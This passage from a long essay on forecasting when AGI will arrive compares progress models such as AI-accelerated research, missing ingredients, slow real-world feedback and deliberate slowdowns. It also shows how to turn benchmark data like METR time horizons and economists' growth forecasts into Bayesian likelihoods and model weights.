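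Kokotajlo found this explanation more convincing than the idea that AI was already accelerating its own development, and in December 2025 he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. But in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that new models had stayed on the faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. A few months of evidence make an early slowdown less likely, but they are not enough to refute an argument about what happens when reinforcement learning gets expensive.

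### A missing ingredient

Patel has spent more than a hundred hours trying to use language models to help produce his podcast. He rates them five out of ten at tasks such as cleaning up transcripts and picking clips. A new human editor might do no better at first, but would notice mistakes, learn what the audience likes and improve over six months. The models don't improve this way, and he thinks this is why large companies have not replaced more of their staff.

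Patel compares working with AI models to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions were. Programs that summarise a long session so that the AI can continue have the same problem. Patel found that Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, often undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

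In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work. He also guessed that if progress stopped that day, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. His view implies that AI can do well on separate tasks for years while employers keep hiring people. It also implies some warning before AI learns as well as a person, because companies rush out new features and would release a flawed version first. Once this learning worked, the value of AI would jump, since every copy could use what the others had learned.

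Two replies to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay agree with much of this but dispute the date. An *AI 2027* co-author gave even odds that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to have automated coding by then and to be speeding up the search for whatever was still missing. If he is right, a missing ingredient would delay AGI only until AI starts to accelerate AI research.

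Greenblatt objects that the ingredient is not really missing. People learn at work by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning does something similar. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs many more examples, but these weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking. A human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, and he expected that companies would soon train models with 10^27, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore quickly surpass everyone. Greenblatt expects AI to take over AI research before it learns that efficiently, because it can practise far more than any person could. The gap Patel describes might therefore not delay AGI at all if the threshold is the SAR, but it matters much more if AGI means replacing nearly all remote workers.

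In Newman's slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, AI has no good strategies for long problems, cannot find the information it needs outside its training data, and still falls for scams. Fixing these weaknesses takes breakthroughs as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Such breakthroughs come only every few years, and AI only doubles the speed of the researchers looking for them.

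The factor is small because of Amdahl's law. If AI does half of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the job takes half as long. If AI could do nine-tenths of it instantly, the job would take a tenth as long. The slow scenario therefore depends more on how many tasks AI can't do than on how good it is at the tasks it can do.

Newman's fast scenario starts from the same shortcomings. Machine-generated training data turns out to work well, so computing power can replace both human data and human talent. AI runs enormous numbers of experiments, and some produce discoveries by luck. This leads to at least one major breakthrough a year, probably including ways for AI to keep useful notes and learn continuously.

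Newman based his estimate of a date on the roughly two years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and its reasoning model o3. He counted one major breakthrough in that time and thought AGI needed several more, so he expected AGI to take at least twice that long. Even in the fast scenario, he had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028. In both scenarios something is missing, and they differ mostly in how quickly researchers find it.

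### Slow feedback from the real world

Even an AI with no obvious gap in its abilities may need experience that takes a long time to collect. A self-driving car company can't put thousands of cars on the road until they are safe, but it needs experience on the road to make them safe. It has to start with a few cars, learn from them and expand. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the economy to adopt AI this way, which is one reason *AI as Normal Technology* describes a change that takes decades.

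Training can run into the same difficulty. Patel notes that when an AI practises a two-hour task, nobody can tell whether it succeeded until the two hours are over. An AI that works day and night at human speed can finish 8,760 one-hour tasks in a year, one after another, but only about twelve that take a month. Running many copies allows more attempts in each round, but doesn't add rounds in which the AI can apply what it learned from the previous one. Faster AI helps only with work that can be sped up, unlike clinical trials or sales campaigns.

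The research loop may also depend on such feedback. A commenter on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that research taste is a skill researchers acquire by running experiments and seeing what happens, not a general talent, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. On this view, an AI could get a head start by reading every textbook, but after that its taste could improve only as fast as experiments produced new lessons.

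On this view, AI should improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and slowest where the results of a decision take months to appear. AI should get perfect scores on benchmarks long before the corresponding jobs disappear. Newman cites Narayanan's point that benchmarks usually miss the problems that are truly hard for AI. This view also implies that no single discovery should enable AI to do every occupation at once, whereas Patel expects learning on the job to have that effect.

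In a joint article in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agreed that the normal-technology view would be wrong if developers built and deployed strong AGI in the near future. They also agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until then, with an effect at least as great as the internet's.

This common ground makes the disagreement hard to settle early. If the decisive evidence against the slow-feedback view is the arrival of strong AGI, it comes too late to help forecast it. An earlier test would have to look at work with slow feedback. If AI went from poor to excellent at running sales campaigns within a year, without years of trial in that business, this would count heavily against the view, whereas another record in mathematics would not.

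### A deliberate slowdown

AGI may also come late because people decide to delay it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar call for coordination.

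Pachocki's limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, not the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still improve its models considerably.

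Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judged a simple version of the perplexity limit to be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. They worried that companies could get around it, since a highly capable model might still predict text badly, for example if it never used the letter Z.

The version they analysed would last at least a few months, but restraint would have to last much longer to support the long hypothesis. If AGI became technically possible in 2028, developers in every capable country would have to hold back for more than twelve years. People who call for a slowdown don't necessarily expect one that long, or any at all. Lifland and his colleagues think a pause is urgent, yet their forecasts assume no substantial slowdown.

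A long slowdown would probably begin with progress rapid enough to alarm governments into acting. Agreements and outside inspectors would follow, and the gap between what companies could build and what they did build would grow. Before the agreements, the evidence would look much like the early part of the research loop. Someone who expects late AGI for this reason should not be surprised if AI takes over a large part of AI research in 2027. The short hypothesis also has to allow for slowdowns.

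### One model can support both hypotheses

The research loop can't simply be assigned to the short hypothesis and the other four models to the long one, as the AI Futures Model shows. Its users set how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. At a setting of 1, all doublings are equally hard. At 0.9, each takes 10% less progress than the one before, and at 1.1, each takes 10% more.

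A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. Start in May 2026 with an AI that completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and suppose that the next doubling takes four months. Ignore changes in spending and any help from AI with research. The date of the Automated Coder then depends on the doubling setting and on how long a time horizon it needs:

| Each doubling takes | One year of human work | 125 years of human work |
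|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | Mid 2028 | Early 2029 |
| The same time | Mid 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 10% more time | Early 2031 | Late 2038 |

The requirement of 125 years is close to one that Lifland has used. Kokotajlo considers it far too high, and in April 2026 he lowered his own requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This disagreement changes the date by about eight months if doublings get easier and by almost eight years if they get harder.

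The full model is just as sensitive to the doubling setting. When a member of the AI Futures team changed only that setting, to 0.99, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything) in March 2044. A SAR comes between the two, so AGI in that sense would arrive at the very end of the middle decade or under the long hypothesis. With Kokotajlo's settings, equally hard doublings delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed the faster doubling time seen since companies took up reinforcement learning, it arrived in 2030.

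Kokotajlo has a theoretical reason for a setting below 1. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. A commenter replied that this argument concerns only the measure. Time horizons could shoot up while AI's usefulness to researchers grew at the same rate as before, which would give no reason to expect the Automated Coder any earlier. One of the model's authors answered that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace human coders. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the doublings are getting easier now, when time horizons are still measured in hours.

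Two settings can also give the same date but different observations. The team member restored the doubling setting and instead changed the current doubling time to 9.5 months. The Automated Coder then arrived in December 2039, only a month earlier than in the previous run. But with a doubling time of 9.5 months, the time horizon grows about 2.4-fold in a year, compared with about 4.5-fold at 5.5 months, the authors' median at the time. A year of measurements could therefore distinguish these two routes to 2040, even though both use the same progress model and give almost the same date.

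New data can change the forecast of a model based on inputs just as much. Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI progress, which estimates how much computing power AGI needs and how fast the supply will grow, first gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The entries under each hypothesis therefore have to be models with particular settings. "The research loop" is too vague, but "the research loop with each doubling 10% easier" can predict both a date and a measurement. All five models have settings that fit either hypothesis:

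| Progress model | AGI by the end of 2030 if | AGI after 2040, or never, if |
|---|---|---|
| AI does AI research | Doublings get easier and research taste improves quickly | Doublings get harder and experiments remain a bottleneck |
| Progress follows inputs | Computing power reaches the necessary level before its growth slows | The necessary level is far beyond what companies can afford by 2030 |
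| An ingredient is missing | Researchers find it by about 2028 | AGI needs several breakthroughs, each many years apart |
| Feedback is slow | Experience in one field carries over to most others | Every field needs its own years of experience |
| Society slows development | Limits are brief or come too late | Limits start early and last for more than a decade |

Some settings are much more plausible than others. It is somewhat hard to imagine slow feedback leading to AGI by 2030, at least if AGI has to do most of the work in the economy. But omitting such an entry from the list gives it a probability of zero, which is a stronger claim than most forecasters would make.

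One forecaster may also need several entries. In December 2025, Lifland put 10% of the probability for the Automated Coder before mid-2027 and another 10% after 2085. Ege Erdil would need an entry close to a catch-all for the half of his probability that lay outside his compute-based model.

### What events have overtaken

Newman published his scenarios in early 2025, and parts of the slow scenario have already proved wrong. In that scenario, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal on their own over a long period) mostly disappoint, and commentators are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well after 2030. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues were reporting that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity" and that Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. AI in the slow scenario also has particular difficulty with problems that take a person more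 than a few hours, but agents at Anthropic now delegate hours of work to other agents.

The slow scenario also assumed that training larger models on more data would bring smaller and smaller gains. OpenAI has since published the perplexity of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures cover one company and one kind of text, and don't show whether larger models, better data or better algorithms caused the change, but the first stage of training is still improving.

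Newman's central claim about the slow path, that gains would stay within well-defined problems, has held up better. Code is easy to check, so success at coding doesn't show that AI can do messier work. Events in 2026 have ruled out a slow scenario in which agents fail at everything, but not one in which they transform programming and struggle elsewhere.

Some expectations at the fast end have also needed correction. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By July, the AI Futures Project had raised that estimate to about 75%. Newman's fast scenario, however, may have been too slow. He thought that AGI before the end of 2028 would take unusual luck, while the AI Futures Project now expects a SAR in 2027. Both forecasts could still be right, because Newman's threshold is higher and covers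 nearly the whole economy.

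## Getting from a progress model to the probability of an observation

A model can give a probability for AGI in every future year without giving one for anything that happens before AGI. Davidson (2021) built such a model in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since learned each year only how much labour and computing power went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. He then asked what probability that person could reasonably give to AGI by 2036.

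### A model that predicts only AGI

In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial that either produces AGI or fails. The chance of success is the same every year, but nobody knows what it is, so each failure lowers the estimate. After n failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is:

1 / (1/f + n/v)

Here f is the first-trial probability, the chance of success estimated before the first year of research. The number of virtual successes, v, measures confidence in that estimate. In two examples from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), f is 1/100, and a hundred years without success lower the estimate to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10.

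With f at 1/2 and v at 1, the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession. In 1956, that rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of developing AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson found this implausibly high. After looking at how long people had taken to develop other ambitious technologies and to settle well-known mathematical conjectures, he favoured values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100.

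If f is 1/300 and v is 1, the chance of AGI in the year after 2020 was 1/(300 + 64), or about 0.3%, because researchers had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020. The chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is about 4%. Extending the count of failures to the end of 2025, with the same f and v, gives AGI a 1.3% chance of arriving from 2026 to 2030 and a 2.6% chance from 2031 to 2040. The remaining 96% is for later dates or never.

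The model thus gives a probability to both the short and the long hypothesis, but not to the appearance of a new AI system that falls short of AGI. The person in isolation never hears about GPT-4 or Claude, and the formula has no term for them. Only another year without AGI changes the estimate, lowering it from 1/369 to 1/370.

This is not the same as a likelihood ratio of one, since Davidson's model doesn't give a release any probability under either hypothesis.

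More elaborate versions also predict only AGI. A trial can be a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system, or a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers. Both were growing quickly, so these versions give higher central estimates for 2036, of 15% and 8% respectively. Davidson also considered a version in which researchers must reach several goals before AGI. That version could predict intermediate events if somebody named the goals, but he left them unspecified and made no assumption about how many of them researchers had already reached.

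Davidson meant his central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 as a starting point for further evidence, so it can help set the prior odds between early and late AGI. In 2022, Epoch AI listed as a weakness that the model's near-term estimates were too high, because they did not account for the AI of the time being far less capable than AGI. They also do not account for progress since then, which most forecasters would take as a reason to raise the estimate.

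### Three steps to a probability

To get a likelihood from a progress model, a forecaster needs to:

1. name a quantity that the model predicts on the way to AGI
2. write down the observation with its measure, threshold and date
3. ask how probable the observation was, as if nobody knew the result.

The right quantity to forecast depends on the progress model. If the model is that AI will speed up its own research, the length of software task that AI can complete is a suitable quantity. If it is that today's AI lacks an ingredient or needs slow feedback from the real world, work that requires judgement is a better test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But the best recent AI models were "borderline above the bar",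 whereas a year earlier the best had been clearly below it. A forecaster could use each progress model to estimate the probability that METR's staff will find at least one such design useful by the end of 2027.

Ryan Greenblatt took this first step in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought AI might progress very fast in 2025, and wrote that this could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, here 50%. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but well short of what he had thought possible.

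A forecasting question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, shows what precise wording involves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions that the institute's expert panel made in late 2025 for the best score on the benchmark's hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

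The wording made it clear that the experts had been too cautious, but not how small the test was. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The expected score of 14% was therefore about two problems. A forecaster should find out how many problems a score represents before giving it a probability, because a little luck can change the result a lot on a test this small.

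The third step is the hardest to do after the event, because people who know a result tend to find that their favourite model predicted it. Forecasts made beforehand avoid this problem. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the record would be by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, when METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she thought her forecast had been much too conservative.

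If no such forecast exists, it helps to divide the possible results into ranges and give each one a probability before looking at what happened. The probabilities must sum to one, so someone who thinks a progress model made 12, 24 and 48 hours each very likely will notice that this is impossible.

### A time horizon under two growth rates

Cotra's forecast can be the basis for a simple calculation. A time horizon of five hours should grow in a year to 40 hours if it doubles every four months, or to about 16 hours if it doubles every seven months.

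Neither figure will be exactly right, so each needs a spread. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so doublings are a natural unit for the spread. Cotra's percentiles fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, a factor of 1.8 in either direction. Part of her uncertainty was about which trend would hold, so someone certain of the trend could use a narrower spread. But progress models also fail in ways nobody foresaw, and her spread seems a reasonable allowance for that.

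The two growth rates then give these probabilities:

| Observation by the end of 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a strong new model | Over 99% | Over 99% | 1.0 |
| Time horizon of at least 12 hours | 98% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Time horizon of at least 24 hours | 81% | 26% | 3.2 |
| Time horizon of at least 48 hours | 38% | 3% | 12 |

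The ratios compare two growth rates, not yet the short and long hypotheses.

The first row is what people usually mean when they say a release has changed their timelines. But strong new models come out often. METR added newly measured models in eleven of the fifteen months from March 2025 to May 2026, according to the update log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Under any progress model that fits recent history, another release within a year is nearly certain.

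The ratio in the last row is large, but it depends on the 3%, which comes from the far end of the bell curve, where the spread matters most. If the spread were a third wider, the ratio for 48 hours would fall from 12 to about 5, while the ratio for 24 hours would fall only from 3.2 to 2.4. A very large ratio is suspect when it depends on one model giving the observation a probability near zero.

### Why a threshold can mislead

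Suppose METR's figure at the end of the year is 18 hours. The forecast was 40 hours under the faster growth rate and 16 under the slower one, so 18 hours should favour the slower rate. But according to the table, a time horizon of at least 12 hours favours the faster rate by 1.4 to 1.

The mistake is to replace a known value with a weaker statement about it. "At least 12 hours" includes results such as 40 and 60 hours, which were much more probable under the faster growth rate but did not happen. A narrow range around the actual result gives the right answer. The probability of a result between 16 and 20 hours was about 6% under the faster rate and about 15% under the slower rate, so the result favours the slower rate by about 2.5 to 1.

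The exact width of the range matters little, because as the range narrows, both probabilities approach zero but their ratio stays close to 0.4. In the limit, this ratio equals the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at 18 hours. Statisticians call this height the probability density and use it in place of a probability for measured values.

A threshold works well if the forecaster chooses it in advance and learns only whether the result passed it, as with many forecasting questions. It is misleading if someone picks it to fall just below a result they have already seen.

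The same care is necessary when a result falls short of a prediction. In August 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* compared GPT-5 with an accelerating curve from *AI 2027*, which showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The commenter called this strong evidence against the curve, because no model was likely to do eight times better within the year. That was a sound judgement about the curve, but many paths to AGI by 2030 didn't require a four-hour horizon by the end of 2025.

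### Steady and accelerating curves

A common difference between progress models is whether AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The measures were Epoch AI's own index of capabilities, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score for mathematics, and a score from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

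Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and measured its error on the later data. It then added the next data point, refitted each curve and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months.

This procedure also suggests basing the spread around a prediction on the curve's errors on data it was not fitted to. A flexible curve can pass close to every point it was fitted to, so a forecaster who based the spread on those small errors would give almost any new measurement a very low probability.

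Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines made the best predictions, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth.

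A single straight line did best on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. If so, the result fits the view that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up better than the view that AI has begun to speed up research in general, since general improvements should have helped on WeirdML too. But the evidence is thin, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

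It matters a great deal for AGI dates that several curves fit almost equally well. The calculation that began with five hours can be repeated for different assumptions about how the doubling time changes:

| Doubling time | Expected time horizon after a year | Probability of at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker | 53 hours | 91% |
| 4 months throughout | 40 hours | 81% |
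| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% slower | 33 hours | 72% |
| 7 months throughout | 16 hours | 26% |
| 9.5 months throughout | 12 hours | 12% |

If an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of 125 years, the first and third rows give dates almost nine years apart. But observing a time horizon of at least 24 hours after one year favours the first row over the third by only 1.3 to 1. A 10% change per doubling has little effect over three doublings, but it compounds to a very large effect over fifteen.

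The current doubling time is much easier to test, because the same observation favours the first row over the last by almost 8 to 1. But someone who expects late AGI because of the third row should be almost as confident of 24 hours as someone who expects AGI by 2030.

### Time horizons near the ceiling of the test

The calculation so far has treated METR's figures as exact, but they are estimates. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI attempt each task several times and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is much shorter (25 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50%), so an observation has to state which success rate it uses.

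The estimates become less reliable as AI approaches the limit of what the tasks can measure. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but only from 14 to 31, and none took longer than 30 hours. Once an AI can do most of these tasks, the curve crosses 50% at task lengths for which there is almost no data.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the model that had set the five-hour record. A doubling time of four months predicts 7.7 hours by then and a doubling time of seven months predicts 6.4 hours, both of which are within the interval.

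Measurement error limits the benefit of waiting longer between measurements. A later estimate from 2026, of at least 16 hours, had an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, which contains both of the predictions for a full year, 16 hours and 40 hours. Adding a measurement error of this size to the spread in the calculation lowers the ratio for a time horizon of at least 24 hours from 3.2 to about 2.5. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

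In March 2026, METR found that reasonable changes to its analysis had large effects on its estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the estimate from 12 hours to just over 7, largely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which the model did very well. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its time horizon to 9 hours, because occasional failures at easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later.

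These effects are almost as large as the difference the calculation is supposed to detect. After a year, doubling times of four and seven months give time horizons that differ by a factor of 2.4, and removing the public tasks changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

Growth rates are more reliable than individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every time horizon doesn't change how fast they grow. "The doubling time over the next year is less than five months" is therefore a better observation than "the time horizon is above 24 hours", if the tasks are long enough to measure both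 the first and the last model.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one remaining bias, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the estimated doubling time would be wrong too.

Doubling the time horizon also does not always require the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A progress model in which AI's underlying ability grows steadily would have predicted a rapid rise in the time horizon between 2 and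 30 minutes. Somebody who expected a constant doubling time might have mistaken that rise for an acceleration.

A new set of tasks can solve the ceiling problem, but it makes comparison with old forecasts harder. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already shortened their estimates of the doubling time in April 2026, partly because the trend was faster on an earlier revision of METR's tasks than on the original set. The description of an observation should therefore specify the version of the test and what happens if METR replaces it or publishes no figure.

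The kind of task matters even more than the version. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with time horizons on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 20 months of progress. Two people who disagree about whether AI has "a time horizon of a week" may be thinking of different tasks.

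Naam takes the gap as a reason to doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but how much it favours late AGI depends on what each progress model predicted. We should expect a large gap if feedback from real work is slow. If AI can get far enough on tasks that are easy to check, the gap counts less against the view that AI will soon automate its own research. The growth of the gap is probably more informative than its size, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

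### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Surveys can supply likelihoods directly if they ask what would happen in a particular scenario. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and others to forecast US growth, employment and other economic figures for a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

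Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the median forecasts of annual growth:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 3.7% | 5.3% |

If AI progress is slow, the median economist expects growth of about 2%. Without any assumption about AI, the economists' growth forecast for 2050 is 2.5%, only one percentage point lower than under rapid progress. Such a difference adds up over decades, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculates that rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. But one percentage point is hard to notice in a single year's figures.

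Suppose that annual growth typically differs from its expected value by 1.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. If the economy grows by 3.3% in 2030, as the median economist expects under rapid progress, this favours rapid over slow progress by only about 1.5 to 1. Average growth of 3.3% over five years would be stronger evidence, about 6.5 to 1 if the yearly deviations are independent. But those five years would have to come after AI had begun to affect growth, which is too late to help forecast AGI by 2030.

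Karger and colleagues found that forecasters' predictions differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it will arrive. A forecaster who expects such AI to have little effect on the economy before 2030 would predict nearly the same growth whether AGI comes early or late. For that forecaster, the likelihood ratio of any ordinary growth figure is close to one.

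The median does not show these differences, so calculating a likelihood also requires knowing how probable each forecaster thought much higher or lower growth was. Growth of 8% a year, for example, would be far above the postwar boom's average of about 4% and very hard to explain without rapid AI progress. It would strongly favour early AGI even if few economists expected it, because they would expect it even less if progress were slow.

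## How much weight each progress model gets

A progress model's weight in the short hypothesis is the probability that the model is correct if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Its weight in the long hypothesis is the probability that it is correct if AGI arrives after 2040 or never.

### Working out the weights

Both sets of weights follow from two judgements about each model: how probable the model is, and how probable early and late AGI are if it is right. Ege Erdil made the first judgement when he gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power captures most of what matters. The AI Futures Model can help with the second, because its simulations show how often a milestone arrives by a given year under one author's settings.

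With P standing for probability, the formula is:

weight in the short hypothesis = P(model) × P(AGI by 2030 if the model is correct) ÷ P(AGI by 2030)

The product on the right is the probability that the model is correct and AGI arrives by 2030. Dividing each model's product by the total for all the models makes the weights sum to one. For the long hypothesis, "after 2040 or never" replaces "by 2030".

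The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. A forecaster considers three progress models. In model A, AI speeds up AI research. In model B, progress slows because its inputs can't keep growing at today's rate. In model C, today's AI lacks an ingredient that AGI needs.

| Progress model | Probability | AGI by 2030 | AGI after 2040, or never | Weight in short | Weight in long |
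|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI speeds up research | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.726 | 0.053 |
| B: inputs slow | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.237 | 0.421 |
| C: missing ingredient | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.037 | 0.526 |

The probability that model A is correct and AGI arrives by 2030 is 0.35 × 0.70, or 0.245. The same product is 0.08 for B and 0.0125 for C, so the total probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.3375. Model A's weight in the short hypothesis is therefore 0.245/0.3375, or 0.726. The forecaster finds B the most probable model overall, but if AGI arrives by 2030, A is probably the correct one. The long hypothesis has a total probability of 0.3325, which leaves 0.33 for the middle decade, so she thinks all three periods are about equally likely.

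She can't choose the weights to suit one side of the argument. To remove A from the long hypothesis, she would have to believe that A cannot lead to AGI after 2040. If she becomes more confident in A, its weight rises in both hypotheses. For example, if she raises A's probability from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowers B's and C's proportionally, A's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.83 in the short hypothesis and from 0.05 to 0.09 in the long one.

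Small probabilities need particular care. If the chance of AGI after 2040 under A were 10% instead of 5%, A's weight in the long hypothesis would almost double, to 0.10. Few people could say with confidence which figure is right.

The example also treats each model as if it made the same predictions in both hypotheses, which is a simplification. Suppose A has a fast version, in which each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last, and a slow version, in which each is harder:

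| Version of A | Probability | AGI by 2030 | AGI after 2040, or never | Weight in short | Weight in long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.667 | 0.008 |
| Slow | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.045 |

A's totals are the same as before, but the fast version now has 92% of A's weight in the short hypothesis and 14% in the long one. If the two versions give an observation different probabilities, they need separate rows.

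### Why more evidence doesn't make the weights unimportant

People who start with different opinions often come to agree as evidence accumulates. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, imagines two investigators drawing balls from an urn. One expects most of the balls to be white, and the other expects most to be black. After only four draws, two of each colour, their opinions are closer.

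Evidence can bring people who chose different weights to agree on which version of a hypothesis is right, but the weights still affect their likelihood ratios. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, and if biased, it lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.9. One person gives 0.6 a weight of 1/2, and another gives it 1/20. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, both are practically certain that the coin, if biased, has a 0.6 probability of heads. But the first person's likelihood ratio for "biased" over "fair" is still ten times the second person's, because they multiplied the same likelihood by different weights.

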